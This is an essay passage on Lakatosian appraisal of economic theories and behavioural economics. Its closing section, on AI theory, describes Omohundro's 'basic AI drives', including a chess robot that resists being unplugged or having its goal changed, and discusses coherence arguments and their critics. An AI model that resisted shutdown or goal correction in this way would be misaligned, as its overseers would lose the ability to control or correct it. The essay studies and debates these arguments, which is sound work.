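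This prediction was novel in all the usual senses. It was surprising, nobody had used it to build the theory, and the rival Keynesian models implied the opposite. Robert Barro supported it in 1977, reporting that American unemployment responded only to unexpected money growth, but in 1982 Frederic Mishkin found that expected growth mattered too. On this evidence, adopting rational expectations brought theoretical progress, but the empirical progress is doubtful.

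Lucas had derived a less famous prediction in 1973. A baker who sees the price of cakes rise has to guess whether people want more cakes or all prices are rising. In a country where total spending fluctuates widely, he will usually suspect inflation and bake no more than before. An increase in spending should therefore raise output less in volatile economies than in stable ones. Lucas looked at eighteen countries and found that most of an increase in spending went into output in the United States, but almost none of it did in Argentina.

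This fact was also novel in a strong sense, though only two of the eighteen countries were highly volatile. In 1988, Laurence Ball, Gregory Mankiw and David Romer offered a rival explanation. They argued that firms change prices only occasionally, but do so more often when average inflation is high, so extra spending then raises output less. They found this pattern in a larger group of countries, even after allowing for volatility. The rival theory had therefore also predicted a novel fact, although it too assumes that firms optimise.

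In *Economic methodology*, his doctoral thesis at Southampton, Hartropp (1985) concluded that rational expectations turned monetarism, which was close to degenerating, into a theoretically progressive programme. But he found very little support for the assumption of rational expectations, whether judged by its plausibility or its usefulness. Lakatos's standards allow both conclusions, because theoretical progress does not require confirmation.

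Economists may have made their most impressive prediction in this area before they adopted rational expectations. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that governments couldn't keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation, because workers would come to expect the inflation and demand higher wages. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment rose together in many countries. Salanti (1994), in *On the Lakatosian apple of discord in the history and methodology of economics*, pointed out that a fact in economics can be new because it did not exist before, not only because nobody knew about it. The joint rise of the 1970s had not yet happened when Friedman and Phelps wrote. But oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, so their theory can't be credited with explaining the whole rise.

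### Keynes and the multiplier

Blaug had claimed in the 1970s that economists joined Keynes because his programme was progressive, but in 1985 Hands used Keynes's success as an argument against Lakatos. Lakatos held that a theory of scientific method must count as scientific the achievements that leading scientists regard as their best. Many economists put Keynes's *General Theory* (1936) among the great achievements of their subject. If it predicted few or no novel facts, Lakatos's method was at fault by his own test.

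Blaug returned to the question in 1991, and his is one of the studies in which Hands thought novel facts seemed to have come to light. The best candidate in Keynes's theory is the multiplier. Suppose that people spend three-quarters of any extra income. If the government spends £100 million on roads, the builders receive £100 million and spend £75 million of it, the shopkeepers they pay spend £56 million, and so on. Total income rises by

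100 × (1 + ¾ + ¾² + …) = 100/(1 − ¾) = £400 million.

British Treasury officials in the 1920s held that public works would merely divert money from private investment, in which case total income would hardly rise.

| Fact | Unknown beforehand? | Not used in building the theory? | Not expected on the rival view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment can last for years | No. Britain had seen it since the early 1920s. | No. Keynes wrote the book to explain it. | Yes. Most economists expected wages to fall until it disappeared. |
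| Public spending raises income by more than the amount spent | Largely. Richard Kahn worked out the multiplier in 1931, but there was little evidence on its size. | Yes. Keynes derived it from an assumption about how people spend their incomes. | Yes. The Treasury expected little or no effect. |

The multiplier therefore counts as novel in every sense, though Kahn deserves some of the credit. The evidence for it is less clear. American unemployment fell from about 17% in 1939 to under 2% in 1943 as the government spent heavily on the war, but the government was also conscripting millions of men. Economists still disagree about whether the multiplier is usually greater than one.

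Keynes also wrongly predicted that people would save a larger share of their income as society grew richer. In the 1940s Simon Kuznets found that the share had been roughly constant in the United States since the 1870s. Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg, and separately Friedman, explained this in the 1950s by assuming that people plan their spending over many years. If so, families whose incomes fluctuate, such as farmers, should adjust their spending less than other families when their income changes from one year to the next. Surveys found that they did, which Keynes's theory gave no reason to expect. This example suits Weintraub's purposes better than anything in general equilibrium theory, because the prediction follows fairly directly from assuming that consumers optimise.

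Keynes thought his assumption about spending was a psychological law, and did not derive it from optimisation. So even if Blaug was right that the Keynesian revolution was progressive, that would not be a success for rational-choice economics.

Hands's contribution to the Capri conference traced how the idea of novelty had changed from Popper to Lakatos and his followers. He later wrote that the followers modified the definition to make the method fit the history of science better. They were adjusting a theory to fit known facts, a practice Lakatos had criticised in science. Hands concluded that economists should avoid standards based on novelty, or at least not make novelty the only criterion of progress. He also cited the historian Stephen Brush, who found little evidence in the history of science that scientists give special weight to novel predictions.

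### The funeral on Capri

The Latsis Foundation helped to pay for the second conference on Lakatos and economics, held on Capri in 1989. Mäki, who was there, described the mood as a "happy funeral". Most of the participants gave up Lakatos's method, including some who had used it for years. Hands, who was also there, remembered a lively meeting.

The papers appeared in *Appraising Economic Theories* (de Marchi and Blaug 1991), a volume of nearly 600 pages. Contributors applied Lakatos's scheme to game theory, demand theory, job search, experimental economics, Austrian economics and many other subjects. The publisher describes the book as a powerful case for assessing rival theories with the help of an explicit philosophy of science. That description is hard to reconcile with Mäki's memory of a funeral, although a contributor could write a careful case study using Lakatos's categories and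 conclude that they don't fit.

Some contributors also thought the method had distracted from better questions. Mäki (1991), in *Comment on Hands*, agreed that the dominance of Popper's ideas had done some harm. Popper rejected both the view that theories are only instruments for prediction and the view that they describe the essences of things, so methodologists had neglected to study how far economists held these views.

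In his retrospective, Mäki sorted the criticisms of Lakatosian economic methodology into five complaints. According to two of them, economics lacks features the method requires.

- **Economics has no stable hard core.** Weintraub's own list illustrates the problem. It includes full relevant knowledge, but in Spence's 1973 model of schooling, employers can't tell able workers from others. Either Spence had left the programme or the core was softer than it looked. Mäki thinks that critics have exaggerated this complaint. Every science has some assumptions that change more slowly than others, and treating the slow ones as fixed may be a reasonable simplification over a short period.
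- **Economists don't generate novel predictions.** Mäki agrees that new models seldom predict facts that nobody had heard of, and that theorists often build a model with the facts they want to explain in mind. He accepts new derivations of familiar facts as some kind of progress but is unsure how much they should count, and Zahar's objection to this sense of novelty applies here too.

The other three complaints are about what Lakatos left out, and Mäki finds them more serious.

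- **The method gives no credit for ordinary supporting evidence.** If taxes on petrol have reduced sales in fifty countries, a finance minister has good reason to expect the same in a fifty-first. By Lakatos's standards, the fifty-first success would bring no progress.
- **The method ignores scientific institutions.** A programme that few people work on will produce few new predictions, and Lakatos's standards will then class it as degenerating. Yet it may have few researchers because journals and universities favour its rival. Behavioural theories of the firm could have suffered from this in 1972.
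- **The method doesn't explain why progress should lead to the truth.** Lakatos knew about this gap. Mäki adds that Lakatos also seems to have thought of truth as a complete and detailed description, whereas an economic model may be true only about one causal mechanism. For example, Spence's model could be right about why some employers prefer graduates, even if nobody can measure how much of their higher pay it explains.

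The first two complaints are less clearly criticisms of economics than they seem. The complaint that economists rarely predict novel facts counts against economics only if economists ought to predict them, and critics of Lakatos deny that they should.

### Inexact laws

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who had never adopted Lakatos's approach, developed an alternative in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992). He drew on John Stuart Mill, who had compared the study of society to that of tides. Physicists in Mill's time knew how the moon and sun pull on the sea, but their predictions for a particular harbour were often wrong because wind and the shape of the coast also affect the height of the water. They did not conclude that the law of gravity was false. Hausman likewise treats the basic principles of economics as inexact laws, which describe real tendencies that other causes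 can hide.

A vague "other things being equal" clause could become an excuse for keeping any principle, since a believer can always blame some other cause. Hausman therefore set four conditions for principles with such clauses. The principle must look like a genuine law and not a coincidence. It must be reliable, so that it usually holds once we allow for known interferences. It must be refinable, so that adding more specific qualifications makes it more reliable. And when it fails, economists must usually be able to say what interfered. "People prefer more money to less" meets these conditions quite well. The independence axiom does much worse, because people violate it in Allais's choices even when nothing obvious interferes.

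On this view, economists are often right to respond to a failed prediction by changing the model and keeping the principle. Hausman criticised their insistence on one theory for the whole subject, but he thought Popper and Lakatos asked for something impossible. Hausman (2023), in *Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos*, a chapter in the revised edition of his book, objects that both men denied there is ever reason to believe that a scientific statement is probably true or close to the truth. An engineer building a bridge relies on such reasons and would have to work very differently without them.

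Hausman agreed with Blaug that economists seldom practise the falsificationism they preach, but thought they were wrong to preach it. Blaug disagreed, insisting in the 1992 edition of *The Methodology of Economics* that producing falsifiable claims about actual economic behaviour "remains the fundamental task of economics". Hands thought Blaug's versions of Popper and Lakatos had always been so similar that it was often hard to tell which he was defending. Losing Lakatos's scheme therefore mattered little to Blaug, who had cared most that theories make predictions.

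Blaug conceded that his falsificationism was incompatible with Popper's own advice to social scientists. In a talk to Harvard economists in 1963, Popper had proposed that social scientists explain what people do by assuming that people act appropriately in their situation. He admitted that this "rationality principle" is not strictly true, but recommended that when an explanation fails, social scientists should blame their model of the situation and keep the principle.

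Hands showed why a follower of Popper can't easily repair the rationality principle, which says that people act appropriately to their situation. If "appropriately" covers whatever people do, no behaviour can violate the principle, so it is unfalsifiable. If it excludes some behaviour, the principle is false, because people sometimes behave that way, and Popper's rules would have us reject it. And if someone finds a version that survives severe tests, Popper has no argument that surviving them shows it is closer to the truth. Anyone who uses the axioms of expected utility to describe behaviour faces the same choice, since redescribing the options, as Broome does, can remove apparent violations.

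The evidence against the independence axiom still counts without Lakatos's method, because failed predictions also count against a theory by Hausman's standards. The complaint that economists predicted few novel facts is harder to assess. A lack of novel predictions counts against a theory only if good theories in its field usually make them, and economists agreed little about which of their theories were good. The results of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu give a separate reason to fault general equilibrium theory, because they show that its assumptions about individuals imply very little about markets. Nobody had an equally clear result for most of the other theories that Lakatos's followers appraised, so their lack of novel predictions could mean either that the theories were poor or that the test was wrong for economics.

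## Behavioural economics as rival or repair, 1994 to the present

Latsis favoured behaviouralism in 1972 and hoped that Simon's way of studying decisions would grow into a full rival to the theory of the maximising firm. In 1994 Nightingale found that it had not. He thought evolutionary economics had taken over most of what behaviouralism might have become, and he judged this newer programme theoretically progressive and incompatible with orthodox economics. In its best-known version, which Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter published in 1982, firms follow routines, such as a fixed mark-up on costs. They look for better routines when profits disappoint, and firms with profitable routines grow by taking business from the rest. Economists can use this approach to study firms that copy each other's routines without assuming that the firms end up maximising profit.

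Twelve years later, Mäki thought economists had moved in the direction Latsis wanted. He pointed to behavioural economics, which combines experiments with psychology, and to new theories about how firms work internally. But many of those theories still assume maximisation. In principal–agent theory, for example, an owner who can't see how hard a manager works chooses the pay scheme that yields the most profit, knowing that the manager will then do whatever is best for himself. This theory looks inside the firm, but the manager's situation still determines his behaviour, much as the market determines the baker's.

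Part of the disagreement is about what counts as behavioural economics. Simon wanted to replace maximisation altogether. The field that grew out of Kahneman and Tversky's work, which Richard Thaler did much to bring into economics, usually changes one part of a standard model. Whether this repairs the old programme or replaces it depends on how important that part was.

### A small bet and a large one

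Expected utility theory explains caution about money by assuming that the richer people are, the less they value an extra dollar. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that explaining caution about small bets this way has absurd consequences for large ones.

Suppose Beth turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, and would do so however rich or poor she was. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, the $110 she might win is worth no more to her than the last $100 she owns. Call the average value of a dollar in that last $100 one unit. Each dollar of the winnings is then worth at most 10/11 of a unit on average. She would still turn down the bet if she were $110 richer, so the next $110 is worth at most (10/11)² of a unit per dollar, and so on. All the money in the world is therefore worth at most

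110 × [10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …] = 110 × 10 = 1,100 units.

Similar reasoning in the other direction shows that each dollar becomes at least a tenth more valuable to her for every $200 she loses. Losing $1,000 would cost her at least

200 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 1,221 units.

So Beth must turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $1 billion, which hardly anyone would do. Even a much weaker reluctance to take the small bet has similar consequences.

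| Beth always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning | She must refuse an even chance of winning any sum, however large, if she might lose |
|---|---|
| $101 | $10,000 |
| $105 | $2,000 |
| $110 | $1,000 |
| $125 | $600 |

Rabin's argument doesn't depend on people refusing the small bet at every level of wealth. Perhaps nobody would, since a billionaire might not care about $100. Suppose we know only that someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever her wealth is below $350,000. At $340,000 she must still refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

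Rabin thought the real cause was loss aversion. If Beth judges each bet separately and gives a dollar lost twice the weight of a dollar gained, she refuses the small bet because the $100 loss counts as 200, which outweighs the gain of 110. She accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,000 because the loss counts as only 2,000, which is less than the gain of 3,000.

James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj defended expected utility by replying that Rabin's problem affects theories in which utility depends on wealth, but not theories in which it depends on income (summarised in Schechter 2006, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*). The four axioms allow an outcome to be either a level of wealth or a change in it, so this defence is consistent with them. However, someone who values changes may choose differently between the same two final fortunes depending on her starting wealth. Her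 starting wealth then serves as the reference point from prospect theory, and critics said that Cox and Sadiraj had conceded the main point under another name.

Giving up the independence axiom doesn't solve the problem either. Safra and Segal's *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (2008) showed that arguments like Rabin's apply to non-expected utility theories in general. Experimenters later found that probability weighting played no part in people's refusals of such bets, which again suggests that the reference point is responsible. Dependence on a reference point is more awkward for the rational-choice programme than Allais's example was. Mongin had thought theorists could do without independence as long as they kept a single ordering of the options, but Beth has no such ordering if her ranking of two fortunes changes with her starting point.

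### Practice as a defence

Charles Plott, who had set out with Grether to discredit preference reversals, offered a different defence in 1996. According to his "discovered preference hypothesis", people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. When a task is new, they act on impulse. After repeated choices with real rewards and feedback, they choose more consistently, and eventually they also allow for other people doing the same. The hypothesis explains away beginners' mistakes, but it also predicts that anomalies should shrink with practice.

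John List tested whether people's preferences depend on which item they already hold, in an experiment at a Florida sports-card show that he published in 2003. He gave each of 148 people one of two pieces of baseball memorabilia, chosen at random, for filling in a survey, and then offered to swap it for the other. If what they held made no difference to their preferences, about half should swap.

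| Group | Number of people | Share who swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Professional dealers | 74 | 45% |
| Other visitors who made at least six trades a month | 30 | 47% |
| Other visitors who traded less often | 44 | 7% |

The inexperienced visitors behaved as loss aversion predicts, and the experienced ones behaved much as standard theory predicts. But people who don't mind parting with things may be more likely to become traders. List addressed this objection in 2011 with an experiment in which he gave some people extra trading experience, and their reluctance to swap declined. He had also reported in 2004 that experienced card traders readily swapped mugs and chocolate bars, although they had no expertise in either.

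This is probably the period's best defence of the hard core by Lakatos's standards. Plott's auxiliary assumption led to a prediction that prospect theory gave no reason to expect, and List confirmed it. But Plott's defence covers only choices that people get to practise, and even there experience doesn't remove every anomaly. In 2005 Plott and Kathryn Zeiler eliminated the gap between buying and selling prices for mugs by training subjects carefully and keeping their answers anonymous. When Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the experiment in 2011, the gap disappeared for mugs but not for lotteries.

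People may also become consistent by adopting market prices as their own valuations. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found in 2003 that bids in repeated markets drifted towards the prices people had just seen. If Ann values a lottery at £4 because it sold for £4 in the last round, she has taken her valuation from the market rather than discovered one she already had.

Behavioural economists had their own explanation for the dealers' behaviour. In 2006 Botond Kőszegi and Rabin proposed that a person's reference point is what she expects to have rather than what she has now. A dealer expects to sell her stock, so parting with a card doesn't feel like a loss. Kőszegi and Rabin already knew about List's results, so their theory accommodated them rather than predicting them. But the theory also implies that ordinary people will swap more readily if they expect to get the chance. Keith Ericson and Andreas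 Fuster found this effect with mugs in 2011, but Ori Heffetz and List failed to find it in 2014.

### Maximisation with extra parameters

In 2010 Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that much of behavioural economics was neoclassical economics in disguise. They wrote that behavioural economists had promised psychological realism but usually kept an agent who maximises a utility function, added parameters to it, and defended the result by its fit to the data. This repeated Friedman's "as if" defence, which behavioural economists had initially rejected.

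One of their targets was the theory of fairness that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. Suppose one person proposes how to divide £10 and another can accept or refuse, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Someone who cares only about her own money should accept any positive amount, but many people refuse £2. Fehr and Schmidt wrote a person's utility as

own money − α × (amount by which the other has more) − β × (amount by which she has more)

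Accepting £2 leaves the other person with £8, a gap of £6, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her. Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses if α is greater than ⅓. She is then maximising her utility, as the textbook consumer does. Berg and Gigerenzer objected that nobody had shown that people weigh up offers this way, and that a formula with more free parameters will almost always fit better.

An extra parameter isn't a sign of degeneration if it helps to predict other behaviour. If we estimate α from the offers a person refuses, it should help to predict what she does in other games. Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann tested this in 2011 by having the same people play several games. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicted the group's behaviour fairly well, but individuals' behaviour much less well.

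Gigerenzer also had an alternative that doesn't involve maximising. In 2006 he, Eduard Brandstätter and Ralph Hertwig proposed the "priority heuristic" for choosing between gambles. Someone using it first compares the worst outcomes, and takes the gamble with the better one if the two differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize. If they don't, the person compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and takes the gamble with the smaller chance if the two differ by at least ten percentage points. Otherwise the person takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

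In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes are 100 for A and 0 for B. They differ by more than a tenth of 500, so the person takes A. In the second choice, both worst outcomes are 0, and their chances, 89% and 90%, are too close to matter, so the person takes D for its larger top prize. The rule reproduces Allais's pattern without estimating parameters for each person, though its designers already knew the pattern. It has done less well with new gambles. Michael Birnbaum and others constructed choices where most people went against it, and it fails when one gamble is much better than the other on average. So the programme that gives up maximisation hasn't clearly outperformed the one that keeps it.

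In *The Unchanging Soul of Neoclassical Economics*, Ostapiuk (2026) explains why economists took up some behavioural ideas and not others. They can accept loss aversion as a different shape for the utility function, and weakness of will as a different way of discounting the future. Simon and Gigerenzer deny that people optimise at all, so their accounts of satisficing and heuristics stayed outside the mainstream. Economists adopted Simon's phrase "bounded rationality", but many took it to mean making the best choice given limited time and information. Ostapiuk calls this a misappropriation, because Simon's agents settle for something good enough.

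### How prospect theory has fared

In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting only the currencies and amounts. The original results held for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 theoretical comparisons, though many of the effects were smaller. This is impressive, especially in psychology, where many famous results have failed to replicate. But Kahneman and Tversky designed prospect theory to fit the original answers, so the replication strengthens the evidence for the anomalies in expected utility theory without giving prospect theory any new successes.

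A test that Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger published in the same year was harder to pass. In cumulative prospect theory, as in Quiggin's theory, the weight of a prize depends on its rank, a feature that theorists had adopted to avoid violations of dominance. Bernheim and Sprenger measured how much of the lowest prize in a three-prize lottery people would give up for a little more of the middle one. When the top prize is reduced until it falls below the middle one, the middle prize becomes the top prize. The theory predicts that its weight will then change abruptly, and with it the amount people would give up. Bernheim and Sprenger found practically no such change.

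In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues brought far more data to the question: people's choices between almost 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to search for the formula that best predicted these choices, restricting some networks to the form of expected utility theory and others to the form of prospect theory, and leaving others freer. Prospect theory predicted the choices better than expected utility theory did, and a network that could let a gamble's value depend on the other gamble in the pair did better than either. Loomes and Sugden had allowed for this kind of dependence in regret theory, but expected utility theory and prospect theory value each gamble independently of the other.

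In 2024 Ryan Oprea questioned whether prospect theory is about risk. Suppose ten of a hundred boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty. Someone who gets the contents of one random box has a 10% chance of $25, and people typically value this at more than its average of $2.50. Oprea also offered a riskless version that paid the total in all the boxes divided by a hundred. It was worth exactly $2.50, but people overvalued it in much the same way. He concluded that they were having trouble with a complicated calculation. Uri Simonsohn and others replied in 2025 that about three-quarters of the subjects had made mistakes on the comprehension questions, and that among the rest the resemblance between the risky and riskless valuations largely disappeared. If Oprea is right, the decision weights describe errors instead of preferences, and defenders of the axioms could again blame an auxiliary assumption,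 that people understand the options.

The largest comparison so far covers much more than gambles. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the behaviour of people left out of its training data better than specialised models did, including a version of prospect theory. Its success shows that human choices contain a good deal of regularity that the theorists' short formulas miss, although a model with billions of parameters doesn't explain why people choose as they do.

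### When fitting the past is enough

The machine-learning studies judged theories on choices that nobody had used to fit them. Economists who work with market data do this much less often. Northcott (2019), in *Prediction versus Accommodation in Economics*, asked when it is enough for a theory to fit past data. He counts only forecasts of future data as predictions, which is a stricter definition than any of Lakatos's. Under it, Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit would count as accommodation.

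Northcott's argument uses a ratio of two probabilities. For evidence E, a hypothesis H and a rival H*, the support that E gives H over H* increases with

p(E|H) / p(E|H*)

where p(E|H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true. Suppose the dollar rose today. One economist says that traders expect higher interest rates, another points to good manufacturing figures, and a third to political trouble abroad. Each can construct a model in which the dollar had to rise, so the ratio for any two of them is 1/1 and the rise favours nobody. Now suppose that before the event one model gave the rise a 60% chance and its rival gave it 20%. The ratio is 3, and someone who had thought the models equally likely should now think the first three times as likely as the second.

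The ratio avoids the difficulty that Musgrave and Carrier found in Zahar's sense of a novel fact, because it doesn't depend on what the theorist knew or when. It also shows when accommodation is good enough, and Northcott considers four such cases.

- There may be no plausible rival. Germany printed money very rapidly in 1923, and nobody has another plausible explanation of the hyperinflation that year.
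- Everyone may already accept the theory and need only a number from it. Astronomers can calculate the mass of a new moon of Jupiter from the motion of nearby objects, because they don't doubt the theory of gravity.
- Further evidence may separate the rivals. If wages in local restaurants have fallen, it helps to learn that a generous owner has just retired and his successor pays new staff less.
- A controlled experiment may exclude the rivals by its design.

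Economists mostly need a commitment to orthodox theory to rely on either of the first two. Northcott takes an example from the philosopher Julian Reiss. In 1963 Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that changes in the money supply are the main cause of fluctuations in income, but at one point they assumed that people confuse amounts of money with what the money can buy. In 2000 Jess Benhabib and Roger Farmer, who didn't cite Friedman and Schwartz, explained the same data with households that all maximise utility. Both explanations fit, so the ratio is 1. But an economist who considers only models with rational agents will ignore Friedman and Schwartz's explanation and regard the data as strong support for Benhabib and Farmer's, which has no other competitor.

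Economists without this commitment have to rely on experiments, detailed local history or successful forecasts. Successful forecasts are hard to make. Northcott cites evidence that predictions of national output more than 18 months ahead are no better than assuming that growth will stay the same, and have not improved in fifty years.

Behavioural economists do fairly well by this standard, since much of their evidence comes from controlled experiments, and Northcott accepts such evidence whether or not one is committed to orthodoxy. He worries, though, about whether people behave the same way outside the laboratory. When behavioural economists turn to market data, they face the same problem as other economists.

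Research on smoking is a good example. In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts maximise utility over their whole lives. If so, smokers who learn that cigarettes will be more expensive next year should start to cut down now. This prediction was not obvious, and in 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy found evidence for it among American smokers. But in 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Kőszegi showed that smokers who keep giving in to temptation would also cut down in advance, as long as they think about the future at all. The evidence therefore barely favours either theory over the other. The two theories still differ on policy, because only in Gruber and Kőszegi's model can a tax on cigarettes make smokers better off by their own standards.

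### Recent verdicts

Ostapiuk concludes that Becker's whole approach, which he takes to represent the "soul" of neoclassical economics, is a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense because its assumptions have become tautologies. He puts utility maximisation, instrumental rationality and equilibrium in the hard core, and argues that Becker protected them by letting utility and rationality mean almost anything. With definitions this loose, a man who gives a kidney to a stranger must have increased his utility, and a student who picks a badly paid career must have made the best choice with the information she had. Ostapiuk extends his conclusion, within limits, to neoclassical economics in general.

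Ostapiuk is right that the bare claim "people maximise utility" excludes nothing. But Lakatos looked for progress in the protective belt of auxiliary assumptions. Becker tried to avoid tautology by assuming that tastes are stable, and with that assumption his theory of addiction made a prediction that could have failed. Ostapiuk replies that the assumption is false because people's preferences change over time. He may well be right, but that wouldn't make the assumption empty. He also doesn't ask whether the rivals outside the mainstream have predicted more new facts.

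In a companion paper, *Neoclassical Economics' Immunisation Strategies Against Behavioural Economics*, Ostapiuk considers whether Popper would have allowed economists to protect their theory in this way. Popper disliked such manoeuvres but accepted some. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers saved Newton's theory by supposing there was another planet, and Popper thought this was legitimate because they could look for it. List's experiment is the nearest equivalent in this debate. If economists instead redefine utility to cover every gift and refusal, they have nothing comparable to test.

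Hausman reached a more favourable verdict in the 2023 edition of his book, where he follows the later history of preference reversals. By 2016, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues were timing people's decisions to find out what caused the reversals, rather than trying to explain them away. As scale compatibility implies, reversals were no longer more common among people who chose the safer bet when pricing was replaced with a non-monetary way of ranking gambles. Hausman thinks economists have become less dogmatic as better experiments have given them evidence they can learn from, though many still want one theory to cover the whole subject.

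Ostapiuk and Hausman disagree partly because they look for change in different parts of the theory. If the hard core is maximisation, most behavioural economists have kept it, and their work is a repair. But Hausman emphasises that no single, complete, transitive and context-independent ranking can summarise what moves people, and that some departures from such a ranking are systematic. If the hard core is instead that kind of ranking, economists who use reference points have already given it up, even when they write the result as a utility function.

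## AI theory takes up the axioms, 2007 to the present

Nearly all the evidence against the axioms concerns human beings. Engineers might build machines that obey the axioms better than people do, as the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman suggested in *Science* in 2015. They described AI researchers as trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, and called it *machina economicus*. If researchers come close to succeeding, economic theory may describe an economy of AI systems better than it has described human economies.

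Second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, illustrate the idea. Someone who values a painting at £100 should bid exactly £100. Bidding £120 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between £100 and £120, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her. People in experiments often bid too much. But a programmer can easily write software that bids its owner's valuation, and an auctioneer dealing with such software could rely on the theory.

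Parkes and Wellman wrote about what designers try to build. Other writers on AI have made a stronger claim, that capable systems will come to satisfy the axioms even if nobody designs them to.

### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this claim in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He considered systems that can inspect and rewrite their own programs. A system with circular preferences will pay to go round the circle, as the car owner does. Omohundro called such weaknesses "vulnerabilities" and held that any system has some unless it maximises expected utility. A system that can rewrite itself would have reason to remove them, so it should end up as the kind of agent von Neumann and Morgenstern described.

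Omohundro's argument gives a reason why the axioms might fit machines even though they don't fit people. Natural selection removes a weakness only if it repeatedly harms animals' survival or reproduction, and few of our ancestors faced anything like Allais's lotteries. A self-improving system could look for its weaknesses before anyone exploited them. If Omohundro is right, the experiments on human subjects are poor evidence about such systems.

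He then argued that systems would have four "drives" whatever their goals: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it wins. Suppose it wins ten a day and its owner is about to unplug it for good. If it lets her, it wins no more games. If it resists, with an even chance of stopping her and then running for another year, its expected number of further wins is ½ × 3,650 = 1,825. So it resists, although nobody gave it a goal of survival. By the same reasoning, it has reason to take over other computers to play more games, and to prevent its owner from changing its goal to winning at draughts.

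However, the calculation depends on the robot's goal. A robot whose only goal was to win its current game would gain little by running for another year. Omohundro started from systems that act in the world to achieve goals. If the goal is to win as many games as possible, almost any amount of extra time or computing power is useful.

### The coherence argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, developed the argument in a series of essays, most fully in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one of his examples, which doesn't require a dealer to exploit the agent, a hospital administrator spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one patient but refuses to spend $500,000 on equipment that would save two. Buying the equipment instead would save one more life and leave her with $500,000. To rule out all such improvements,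 she has to spend as if a life were worth some fixed amount, and fund whatever saves lives for less than that per life. She then behaves as if she were maximising a utility function, even if she finds it distasteful to put a price on a life.

Yudkowsky extended this reasoning to choices under uncertainty and mentioned several theorems he thought supported the same conclusion. He compared them to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". In another essay he argued that sufficiently optimised agents will at least appear coherent to us, because if we could spot an advanced system wasting what it values, the system could probably spot it too and stop.

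In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT, set out the reasoning behind such claims roughly as follows. A strategy is "dominated" if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

1. Unless an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function, the agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
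2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will maximise the expected value of some utility function.

Writers on AI typically add that such agents are likely to pursue goals persistently, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down. This claim makes the argument important for safety, and critics attacked it before they questioned the rest.

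### The twitching robot

In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a researcher at Berkeley, objected that we can infer nothing about how an agent will behave from the fact that it maximises expected utility, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. His example was a robot that only twitches. If a random number generator drives its motors, it might twitch left, right and right in its first three seconds. A utility function could award one point each second for making the twitch that this robot in fact makes, given everything that has happened so far, and nothing for doing anything else. The robot would then score three out of three, the maximum.

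A twitching robot can maximise utility without gathering resources or defending itself. If someone unplugs it in the fourth second, we can say it wanted to stop twitching then. A dealer can't exploit it either, because whatever he gets it to do counts as what it wanted.

Shah's construction works because it assigns utility to whole histories instead of to the state of the world at one time. Doing so is sometimes legitimate. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Similarly, if Yudkowsky's administrator had promised the transplant to the patient's family and cared about keeping the promise, buying the equipment would no longer clearly be an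 improvement.

Richard Ngo took the objection further in his 2019 post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. If preferences must be about states of the world at a single time, coherence is demanding, but there is little reason to expect every advanced agent to be coherent, because an agent can care about how things come about. If preferences can be about whole histories, every agent is automatically coherent. Real agents also never face exactly the same choice twice. A man who swaps an apple for a pear on Monday and a pear for an apple on Tuesday may have inconsistent preferences, or he may like variety, and we can't tell which from the two swaps. Broome raised the same difficulty for the car owner in his reply.

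Shah thought people would probably build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful, so he did not conclude that advanced AI would be harmless. But this is a prediction about people, and he thought it didn't follow from the theorems. Defenders of the coherence argument often reply that training supplies the missing step, because developers usually score a system on what it achieves. A system that wanders in circles will score badly, so training will tend to remove the habit. This reply is reasonable, but it turns the argument into one about selection, with limits much like those on Alchian's argument about firms. Training can remove waste only if the waste lowers the score in situations the system encounters during training, and only if training finds a better alternative.

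### Pressure towards coherence

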